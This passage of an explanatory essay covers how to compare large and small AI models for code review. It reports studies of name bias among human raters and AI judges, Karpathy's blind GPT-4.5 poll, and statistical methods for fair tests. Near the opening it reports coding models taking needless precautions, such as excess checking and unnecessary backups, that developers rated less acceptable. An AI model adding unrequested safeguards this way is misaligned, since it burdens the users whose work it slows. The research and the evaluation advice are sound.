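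This result suggests that some of Opus's lead over Sonnet in Foresight-SWE may come from guarding against more things in general, since Foresight-SWE doesn't penalise needless precautions. Sol and Luna, which took needless precautions about equally often, also had similar scores in Foresight-SWE. The link is only suggestive, because Luo and colleagues also counted repeated tests and unnecessary backups, which wouldn't help a model avoid a later defect.

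Needless precautions make code less acceptable to developers, even when it works. Twenty developers rated 800 runs that had completed their tasks, without knowing which model had produced each one. They gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the others, and would have accepted 38% of them unchanged, compared with 78%. Ordinary tests would miss this problem, because 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions passed.

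The models responded much better to limits in the user's instructions than to facts about the risk. When the instructions stated how much checking to do, the share of runs with excess checking fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. When the evidence showed that a failure couldn't happen, the share with needless precautions fell only from 39.2% to 30.2%. This second group is the closest to judging an edge case. In it, Opus took needless precautions in 48.7% of runs and Sonnet in 23.3%, while Sol, Terra and Luna ranged from 26.7% to 30.7%.

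In those tasks the probability of trouble is zero, so a model can get them right without estimating it. The lock that prevents corrupted records is a harder case. Simultaneous requests are possible but rare, and the right answer depends on whether they would corrupt records once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000.

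## What people see when they know which model they are reading

A programmer who reads a warning that simultaneous requests could corrupt the records can't easily check how likely that is. But the programmer usually knows which model wrote the warning, and may take it more seriously from a flagship model than from a cheap one. To measure this effect, researchers keep the model or its output the same and change only what they tell people about it.

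### One model, three descriptions

For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues recruited 162 online workers in the United States to do three tasks with a chatbot. Each person first saw a page giving a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model than the one they would use for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. For example, someone might read about GPT-5 while GPT-3.5 wrote the replies.

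The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. They differ in generation as well as tier, so people learned from the page how capable a model was supposed to be, but not how many parameters it had. The tasks were to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

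The table shows what people expected of the model before they used it.

| Model described on the page | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real one | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| The real one | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Worse than the real one | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The gap of 0.67 points in perceived intelligence is about two thirds of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each of the top and bottom rows, the person from the top row would give the higher rating about 68% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the unflattering descriptions, which lowered the rating by 0.54 points compared with accurate ones. The flattering descriptions raised it by 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

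In the paper's description of the procedure, this first questionnaire comes before the page that described the model. If that were right, the page couldn't have caused the gap, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand experiments. Everywhere else in the paper, the page comes first, so the description is probably badly worded.

After the three tasks, people who had read a flattering description lowered their ratings, and people who had read an unflattering one raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close. They report no statistical test of the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how large or reliable it was.

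The comparison is still worth taking seriously because the group with flattering descriptions worked with weaker models, since nobody using the best model could read about a better one. Of its 54 members, 36 used a bottom-tier model and none used a top-tier one. In the group with unflattering descriptions, 36 used a top-tier model and none used a bottom-tier one. If people had judged only by their experience and could perceive the real difference, the group with unflattering descriptions should have had the higher ratings. Higher ratings in the group with flattering descriptions would therefore mean that the descriptions outweighed the real difference between the models.

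Another of the paper's results is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it seems. With the real model held constant, ratings fell further when the page's description was more exaggerated. This would happen even if experience had completely removed the description's effect, because higher first ratings would have to drop more to reach the same final rating. The result confirms only that the page affected the first rating.

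### Did people notice better work?

GPT-5 graded the finished work without information about the descriptions. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's tier, and by 0.14 with each step from an unflattering to an accurate to a flattering description. The second increase could easily be chance. Its margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so the true effect could also be almost as large as that of a real tier, although Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description made no difference to quality.

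Changes in people's opinions of the model were not detectably correlated with the grades their work received (−0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence). Opinions tended to rise when people said that the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and when they had become more confident about doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). The link with expectations is unsurprising, since saying that a model fell short is almost the same as saying that you now think less of it. The link with confidence is more informative because those questions asked people about themselves.

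The grades were also noisy. Their overall correlation with the average of three human raters was only 0.30, and for the funny phrases it was 0.16. The human raters agreed with each other no better, as we would expect when people grade humour. Noise weakens any correlation with the grades, so people may have responded to quality more than these figures suggest. Still, the grades were good enough to distinguish the real tiers, and people's changes of opinion showed no sign of following the quality the grades measured.

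The study tested many relationships but did not correct its p-values for this. The gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) is strong enough to remain significant after a correction, but the gap in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not, even with a simple correction for testing two measures.

The description may also have changed how closely people checked the model's work. In the task with the initials, people who thought they had a better model sent more and shorter messages than those who thought they had a worse one. Their entries were also closer to the chatbot's wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 means identical). People who copy more from a model they believe is strong might also miss more of its errors. But this is a guess about a different task, and the two groups used different models, which may explain some of the copying.

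Such differences were small for the picture and the job application. The initials task was the most open-ended, so expectations may matter most when it is unclear what a good answer is. But it also always came last, so the effect may instead have grown over the session.

### The same model with three stars or five

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in the United Kingdom a choice of two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were actually GPT-4o mini. About half of the participants also saw an energy grade for each chatbot, a poor F for the five-star version and a good B for the three-star one.

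Of the people who saw just the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star version, while 39.3% of those who also saw the energy grades did. Klesel and Messer then compared the ratings within this second group.

| | Chose five stars (105 people) | Chose three stars (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality (median) | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Satisfaction (median) | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Messages sent (median) | 4.0 | 4.5 |

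If we picked one person at random from each column, the one who chose five stars would give the higher quality rating about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, like the relief some patients get from a pill with no active ingredient.

The participants chose their own version, though, so the stars may not have caused the lower ratings. People who give up two stars to save energy may be more sceptical of AI or stricter raters, and would then have given lower ratings whatever the label. The energy grades may also have affected the ratings, because the three-star version in this comparison was also the greener one.

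The experiment could partly answer this objection, because it randomly assigned who saw the energy grades, and that group contained far more three-star users. If the label lowers ratings, the whole group should have rated the chatbot slightly lower than the people who saw only stars. Klesel and Messer do not report that comparison. It wouldn't separate the effect of the stars from that of the energy grades, but it would show whether the lower ratings reflected more than differences between the people who chose each version.

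### Comparisons with the names hidden

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, including Chatbot Arena. That goes further than their evidence, because Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two competing models until after the vote. Voters may recognise a model by its style, but they aren't told which one is supposed to be better.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, gives its price as 30 times that of GPT-4o for input and 15 times for output. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried it for a few days and put its pretraining computation at ten times that of GPT-4. He found everything a little better, but not in ways that were easy to point to. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had felt similar, and he remembered a hackathon where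 people struggled to find clear examples where GPT-4 was better.

Karpathy tested that impression, which closely resembles a programmer's feeling that the large model has better judgement. He gave five prompts to GPT-4.5 and an older model, posted the answers without saying which model wrote which, and asked people to vote. The older model won four. Willison identifies it as GPT-4o, while thezvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, calls it GPT-4.

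OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that the company's testers preferred GPT‑4.5, the larger model, to GPT-4o in 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. The 63.2% figure is for professional queries, according to a comment that thezvi quotes. The announcement doesn't say whether the testers knew which model had written each answer.

The two results are compatible. If people prefer GPT-4.5 on 57% of prompts, it will still lose on at least four prompts in a set of five about 11% of the time. More voters wouldn't have helped, because they would only have established which answers were more popular on those five prompts. Karpathy's poll is therefore poor evidence that the smaller model was better, but much better evidence that the larger model's superiority wasn't obvious, since an obvious advantage would have shown up on most of the prompts.

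Some admirers of GPT-4.5 decided that the voters had bad taste. One wrote that many people can't rank writing because they can't recognise good writing. That may be true, but the admirers would probably not have questioned the voters' taste if GPT-4.5 had won. Experienced editors could test the idea by judging a larger set of answers without the models' names. If the editors agreed with one another and preferred GPT-4.5, that would support the admirers' claim.

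Thezvi, who thinks GPT-4.5 has excellent taste, preferred its answer on only two of the five prompts and called this "a super disappointing result". The same article reports a consensus that GPT-4.5 had "big model smell", users' phrase for an intangible depth. The people who noticed it knew which model they were using.

High expectations also make people judge a model more harshly. On the afternoon GPT-4.5 was released, the critic Gary Marcus called it "mostly a nothing burger" and presented it as proof that his long-standing doubts about making models larger were right. Another user called it the best model anywhere. Karpathy concluded that informal trials leave too much room for confirmation bias and use too few examples.

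Hiding a model's name works only if readers can't identify the model from its answers. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site where people voted on pairs of answers before learning which model they had favoured. Its creator evened out the length and formatting of the answers so that voters couldn't recognise the models by their style. The results users posted were fairly evenly split, although people with a surprising result may have been more likely to post it. GPT-5 and GPT-4o come from different generations, so the site didn't test the effect of size.

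### Why a blind vote still misses subtle errors

A blind vote removes the influence of the model's name, but it measures only what voters like. Suppose two models review the bill-splitting function. One approves the code in a clear, confident review, and the other mentions the lost cent in a clumsy one. If 10% of voters do the division, they will all choose the clumsy review. If the other 90% judge by style and 60% of them choose the clear review, the clumsy one gets 46% of the vote (10% + 36%) and loses, even though every voter would have preferred it if they had known about the cent.

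In this example, one voter in six would have to notice the error for the better review to tie. Few readers notice subtle errors, so the better review will often lose. A review that reports a nonexistent boundary error can win votes for the same reason.

The five prompts in Karpathy's poll asked for writing, where quality is mostly a matter of reader preference. For error detection, preference is only an indirect measure of whether the answer is correct. The win rates from OpenAI's testers have the same limitation.

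### AI judges also respond to names

Replacing the voters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts on the same ten titles. The three models then picked the best post for each title, judging the posts without model names, with the correct names, and with two sets of wrong names.

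The table shows how often each judge picked the post it had written, depending on the name above the post. A dash means the paper does not clearly state the figure.

| Judge | No name | "ChatGPT" | "Claude" | "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | – | 25.8% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | – | 51.4% | 11.3% |

Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time when they had no name on them, 11.3% when they were labeled "Gemini", and 51.4% when they were labeled "Claude". The Gemini label lowered the rate more than the Claude label raised it. Similarly, the unflattering descriptions in Morabito and colleagues' study moved ratings more than the flattering ones did.

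In one of the false-label conditions tested by Saraf and colleagues, Gemini gave about half of its votes to posts labelled as Claude's, and Claude gave more than half to posts labelled as ChatGPT's. The judges seem to have responded to the reputation of the name, not to whether it was their own. These results contradict the paper's claim that the judges in this condition favoured posts they believed to be their own.

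The names of the competing posts changed at the same time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one name. There were also only 30 posts, and the paper reports no significance tests. When the judges scored coherence, informativeness and conciseness separately, the names moved the scores by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 points in the votes. Informativeness scores changed the most, while conciseness, which a judge can check by looking at the text, hardly changed.

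In a small experiment in September 2026, three open-weight models reviewed 63 short Python programs, each in a sound version and a version with known bugs. They decided whether to merge each program immediately or test it first. The prompt gave three minutes as the time needed for a test and two hours as the time lost by merging a bug. For each version, only the name of the model that had supposedly written the code changed.

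GPT-OSS-120b became more cautious whenever the prompt said who wrote the code. Even the description "an external assistant", which has no reputation, lowered its probability of merging by 20 percentage points. Naming a Gemma model as the author switched 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, was 19 points more likely to merge code labeled Claude Opus 4.6. Invented names also raised its probability of merging by about 8 points, so less than 60% of the 19-point increase can come from Claude's reputation. When the instructions were in Polish, the Claude name added only 3 points.

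Each reviewer model had stable preferences among the names, but their rankings differed, so the preferences didn't simply come from a common view of which models write good code. Someone who uses one model to compare two others could therefore get a consistent result that a different judge would not reproduce.

These shifts are changes in the threshold for complaining. The experiment averaged its results over sound and buggy programs, so it doesn't show whether a name also made the reviewers worse at telling them apart. Qwen had little room to get worse, since without a name its average probability of asking for a test was 91% for buggy programs and 84% for sound ones. If those are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is only about 0.35. The reviewers also worked without extended reasoning, and a person had checked only 10 of the 63 pairs of programs, while an AI agent checked the rest.

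### From impressions to errors

No published experiment appears to have shown developers the same review comments under different model names (a label swap). The studies with human participants cover pictures, job applications, jokes and general satisfaction. In the one study that involves bugs, models review the code, and the name that varies is that of the code's author. Applying these findings to people who read code reviews is therefore an inference.

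The model's name probably matters less when a comment is as easy to check as the one about the lost cent. But it can still influence whether the programmer bothers to do the arithmetic.

Suppose a large and a small model each make 20 comments, ten of which are right. The programmer investigates 80% of the large model's comments and 40% of the small one's, because the large one has a better reputation. On average, the programmer confirms eight errors from the large model and four from the small one. An accurate log of confirmed errors would list twice as many for the large model, even though the two reviews were equally good.

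The share of investigated comments that turned out to be right would be a better measure. It would be half for both models, 8 of 16 for the large one and 4 of 8 for the small one. This works only if the programmer doesn't choose the most promising comments to investigate, and it still doesn't account for errors that neither model mentioned.

Readers' expectations can affect their judgment most when they are reading a model's advice on whether an edge case is worth fixing. Incidents are so rare that a programmer has little besides the model's reputation to judge the advice by. A programmer who reads that simultaneous requests are too unlikely to matter may see good judgment if the advice came from a flagship model, but a failure to understand the problem if the same sentence came from a cheap one.

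## How to run a comparison that expectation cannot decide

There is no standard procedure for comparing two models fairly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge. But the main ways a comparison can go wrong are well known, and most of the work of preventing them is done before either model runs.

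### Before the first run

The tester first writes down the claim and the result that would refute it. The claim might be that the large model catches at least ten percentage points more of the flawed functions than the small one, and flags no more of the sound ones. If the whole 95% interval for the large model's lead lies below ten points, the claim is refuted. If the interval runs from 3 to 17, the large model is better, but perhaps not by enough to justify its price.

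Without a written claim, a tester can look through the results and report whichever comparison came out well. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI reviewers search 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts for 150 planted errors, three times each. Song's earlier report had found that a model reviewed its own work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced the work (p = 0.008), but that test used only the first run. The fresh-session reviews had an F1 of 37.2% in that run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. Across all usable runs, their lead was no longer significant (p = 0.26).

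The plan should also cover failed calls. Fourteen of Song's calls crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash was significant with these calls left out (p = 0.020), but not with them counted as reviews that found nothing (p = 0.071).

Testers should decide in advance how large a difference matters. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag set five points as the smallest rise in false alarms that would justify switching prompts. The measured rise was 5.4 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 6.7. Because the interval was above zero but included five, the data showed a rise but not whether it exceeded the margin. Choosing the margin after seeing these results would have let Farrag pick either answer.

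The models should belong to the same family and release, and run with the same harness, prompt and reasoning-token limit. Song's reviewers came from different developers and ran under different system instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the model. The tester should also log how each request reached the model. Farrag ran out of credit with one service and had to send some requests by another route, but the log made it possible to confirm that the main result held without those requests.

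A small pilot is worth running. Farrag's pilot covered 5% of the tasks and exposed a wrong function name. Because of that error, reviewers had been told that no program in one collection could be loaded.

### Collecting the items

Each bug fix in a project's history provides two versions of the code to review, the flawed one and the patched one from just after the fix. A test should fail on the flawed version and pass on the patched one. The models then review the two versions in separate sessions so they can't compare them. Without the patched versions, the small models that flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time would have looked perfect.

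The fixes should be more recent than both models' training data, so that neither training set can contain them. Using private test items also prevents this. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST's new programme withholds its test data from models until they are tested.

Planted errors are more convenient, but they may be too easy to find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites a 1987 book on software reliability that made this objection. If both models catch nearly every flaw in the pilot, the tester needs harder items, which should come from more difficult projects. Keeping only the items that the small model missed would give the large one an unfair advantage.

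### Running the models and scoring the results

Each model should review each item several times, because the result of a single run depends partly on luck. Farrag had second answers for 167 cases in which a model had rejected a program labelled correct, and in 28 of them the second answer accepted the program. Results can vary even more in open-ended searches. One of Song's reviewers found 56 of the 150 planted errors in its first run, 37 in its second and 29 in its third.

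Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove this variation, because doing so can change the behaviour under test. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If the large model catches a flaw in 60% of runs and the small one in 40%, the lowest temperature could turn these rates into 100% and 0%.

Before anyone reads the reviews, a program should replace the models' names with codes and shuffle the order. The prompt should specify the same format for both models, such as the faulty line, an input that triggers the failure, and one sentence on what goes wrong, so that style doesn't reveal which model wrote a review. The scorers can also guess which model wrote each review, and if they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

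Differences in style can also distort automated scores. Song's program matched findings to the answer key partly by keywords. The key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in one set were in English, so the program may have missed correct findings.

Before seeing any reviews, the tester should write an answer key that states what a reviewer must say to get credit. The reviewer should have to describe the fault correctly as well as locate it. Song's program could credit a finding that gave the right line number but described the wrong fault. Requiring a correct description prevents a model from scoring well with vague remarks about suspicious lines.

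Some correct findings won't be in the key, and Song's program counted these as false alarms. So a second scorer, who also doesn't know which model wrote what, should check every unlisted finding from both models, if possible by running the input that supposedly fails. If a patched twin turns out to have another fault, it is not a clean control, and the tester should drop the pair for both models.

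The scorers also need testing. Farrag used two models to judge whether explanations identified the right bug. He first tested them on 30 explanations rewritten to blame an unrelated line, and they rejected all 30.

### Separating the model from its name

Blinding removes the effect of the model's name but doesn't measure it. To learn how much the name affects a programmer's impression, the tester has to show names and make half of them false, so that some of each model's reviews carry the other model's name. Each reader sees a random selection and never sees the same review twice.

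The table shows invented average ratings from such an experiment, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Shown as the large model | Shown as the small model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the large model | 7.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Written by the small model | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Average | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, 6.3 − 5.7 = 0.6. The effect of the name is the difference between the column averages, 6.6 − 5.4 = 1.2.

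Someone who reads reviews labeled with the correct model names sees only two of the four cells, 7.0 and 5.2. The 1.8-point gap is the sum of the two effects, and two thirds of it comes from the name. When the names are swapped, the small model's reviews score higher, 6.2 to 5.6.

Putting the large model's name on a review raises its score by 1.4 points if the large model wrote it and by 1.0 if the small model did. The 0.4-point difference is the interaction. If it is real, readers reward the name more when the review is better, perhaps because they are more willing to check a difficult remark from a model they respect.

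An interaction is hard to establish, however. If each cell has 50 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error is about 0.55 for the effects of the model and the name, and 1.1 for the interaction. The effect of the name would be clear and the effect of the model would be barely distinguishable from zero, but the interaction could easily be due to chance. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the other two effects takes four times as many ratings.

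Morabito and colleagues used a larger version of this design but mainly compared groups that had used different models. Comparing row and column averages avoids this problem because each name appears equally often with each model. Two other steps in their procedure are worth copying. Participants had to pass a short check that they had taken in the description, and they learned about the deception afterwards.

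The tester can add a third column for reviews shown without a model's name, to see whether the large model's name raises ratings or the small one's lowers them. If some of the reviews contain false remarks, the tester can also count how many true and false remarks readers accept under each name. Accepting more of both under one name would suggest that the name makes readers less strict. If they accept more false remarks but no more true ones, the name makes them worse at telling the two apart.

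### How many items the test needs

Suppose the two models have now reviewed 230 flawed functions. The large one caught 115 (50%) and the small one 92 (40%).

| | Small model caught it | Small model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Large model caught it | 69 | 46 |
| Large model missed it | 23 | 92 |

The models agreed on 161 functions. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, these carry no information about whether one is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 69 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of them. With b wins for the large model and c for the small one, the test statistic is

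χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|46 − 23| − 1)² / 69 ≈ 7.0

If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each one as a fair coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares models' command of Yiddish, uses this version. If the large model wins 10 of 13 disagreements, the probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction is 9%, so the lead could be luck.

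The number of items needed depends on the expected gap δ and on D, the share of items on which the models disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula that, written in these terms, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that if the gap is real, four such tests in five will detect it. To detect 50% against 40% when the models disagree on 30% of items, the tester needs

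n = 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 228

If the models disagreed on only 20% of items, 149 would be enough. But detecting a five-point gap with 30% disagreement would take about 930. A tie on 230 items would have a margin of error of about seven points, just small enough to rule out the ten-point lead in the example claim.

Giving both models the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. With separate sets, detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take about 385 items for each model. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one. Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. In one example, comparing 65% with 60% required 1,028 items, but users of three out of five tools and formulas would get 515 if they adjusted the result for pairing in the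 obvious way.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that a small test set can reliably detect only large improvements. Many of the comparisons between sibling models have this limitation. In Patel and colleagues' test of anticipation, Opus 5 fully handled 52 of the 212 tasks and Sonnet 5 handled 36. If there were 40 tasks that only one of the two models handled, Opus 5 handled 28 of them and Sonnet 5 handled 12. Two equally capable models would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If there were 76 such tasks, the split was 46 to 30, and the probability is about 9%. The totals don't show which is true, so a published comparison should include the results for each item.

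The tester should run the same test on the patched twins to compare false alarms. It also helps to count the pairs each model gets completely right, meaning it flags the flawed version and passes the twin. A model that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags at random gets at most a quarter of the pairs right on average. The score still depends on the model's threshold for flagging, so the tester should report it alongside d′, not in place of it.

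### Ten runs on one item are not ten items

A tester who runs a model on 20 functions ten times each has 200 answers, but using n = 200 to calculate the margin of error would be a mistake. Suppose the model always catches the error in ten of the functions and always misses it in the other ten. The repeated runs then add no information about how it would do on new functions. Its 50% hit rate has a margin of error of about 22 points, based on n = 20, whereas n = 200 would give about seven.

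Most models are less consistent than that, so repeated runs help, but only to a point. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across items, from 0 to 100%. Two runs per item reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Four times as many items would reduce the variance by three quarters.

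The simplest solution is to calculate each model's hit rate on each item and then average the differences. If the large model catches a flaw in three runs out of four and the small one in one out of four, that item contributes +0.5. With s as the standard deviation of these differences and n as the number of items, the 95% interval is

average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

McNemar's test needs a single yes or no for each item, so the tester must choose in advance how to combine repeated runs, such as by taking the majority of five. NIST has used a more elaborate method, a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and separates the sources of variation.

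Similar items cause the same problem as repeated runs. On one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Farrag therefore grouped each Python problem with its Java translation, and Alharbi grouped all reviews of the same planted error. Five time-zone bugs from one project may also provide little more evidence than one.

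### Errors that nobody found

In code without an answer key, the number of flaws that both models missed is unknown. Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and software engineers have long applied it to inspections by treating each reviewer's findings as a catch. If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

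N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Song's experiment is a good test of the formula because the total number of planted errors was known to be 150. One reviewer found 56 of them, a second found 64, and they had 35 in common.

N = 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

Together the two reviewers had found 85 different errors, so the formula implies that about 17 remained. In fact 65 did.

The formula assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the remaining errors. The first reviewer found 35 of the second's 64 errors, or 55%, and the formula uses this as the first reviewer's hit rate for all errors. The actual rate was 37%. Errors that one reviewer notices tend to be obvious ones, which the other also notices. The overlap provides no evidence of errors that neither reviewer can detect.

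People share blind spots too. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on requirements documents with known defects that NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attribute low estimates to assumptions that software doesn't meet. With four or five inspectors, a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report that most evaluations recommend that version.

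Four models may not work as well as four people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that when models and human experts listed the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer, the models' lists overlapped much more than the experts' did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. So although two sibling models are a good choice for measuring the effect of size, they are a poor choice for estimating how many errors remain.

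False findings, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each of Song's reviewers had also reported 30 imaginary errors, all different, and nobody had checked them, the estimate would have been 86 × 94 / 35, or about 231. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. The estimate also rises when two reviewers look for different kinds of error, because their findings overlap less.

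The tester should therefore verify the findings first and then treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the code is clean. Ranking the models doesn't require an estimate. If one model finds 64 real errors and the other finds 56 in the same code, the first has the higher hit rate, whatever the total number of errors.

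### A version for one person

A programmer can run a smaller test in an evening or two. It needs 20 recent bug fixes from projects the programmer doesn't work on, so the bugs won't be familiar. For each fix, a short script randomly picks the code from before or after the fix and sends it to both models with the same prompt. The script then shows the two reviews in random order without the models' names, which it saves in a file that stays closed until the end.

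The programmer reads each pair, chooses the review that seems to have the better catch, and writes the choice down. After all 20 pairs, the programmer opens the file and counts how many of the chosen reviews came from the larger model. If the reviews were indistinguishable, the chance of choosing the larger model's review 15 or more times would be about 2%, and the chance of choosing it 14 or more times would be 6%.

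A lower score doesn't show that the models are equal. If the larger model's review looks better 70% of the time, the programmer has only a 42% chance of choosing it 15 times or more.

A score of 15 shows that the programmer can see a difference between the two models' output and prefers the larger model's. The difference might be a more confident tone or a habit of listing alarming possibilities. To find out whether the reported errors are real, the programmer has to run the inputs that supposedly fail and compare each remark with the project's fix, ideally before opening the file of names.

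Checking whether the reported errors are real can change the result. Suppose the programmer chose the larger model in 15 of 20 pairs, but after checking, the larger model has the better real catch in only eight, the smaller model has it in six, and neither does in the other six. If the models were equally good, the larger one would do at least this well about 40% of the time. The programmer would have seen a real difference between the reviews, but would have no good evidence that the larger model finds more errors.

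About half of the 20 pieces of code will already contain the fix, and reporting the repaired bug in one of these is a false alarm. Ten items are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely, but they are enough to identify a model that flags everything. The same script can handle 230 fixes as easily as 20, and most of the extra work is in checking the catches.
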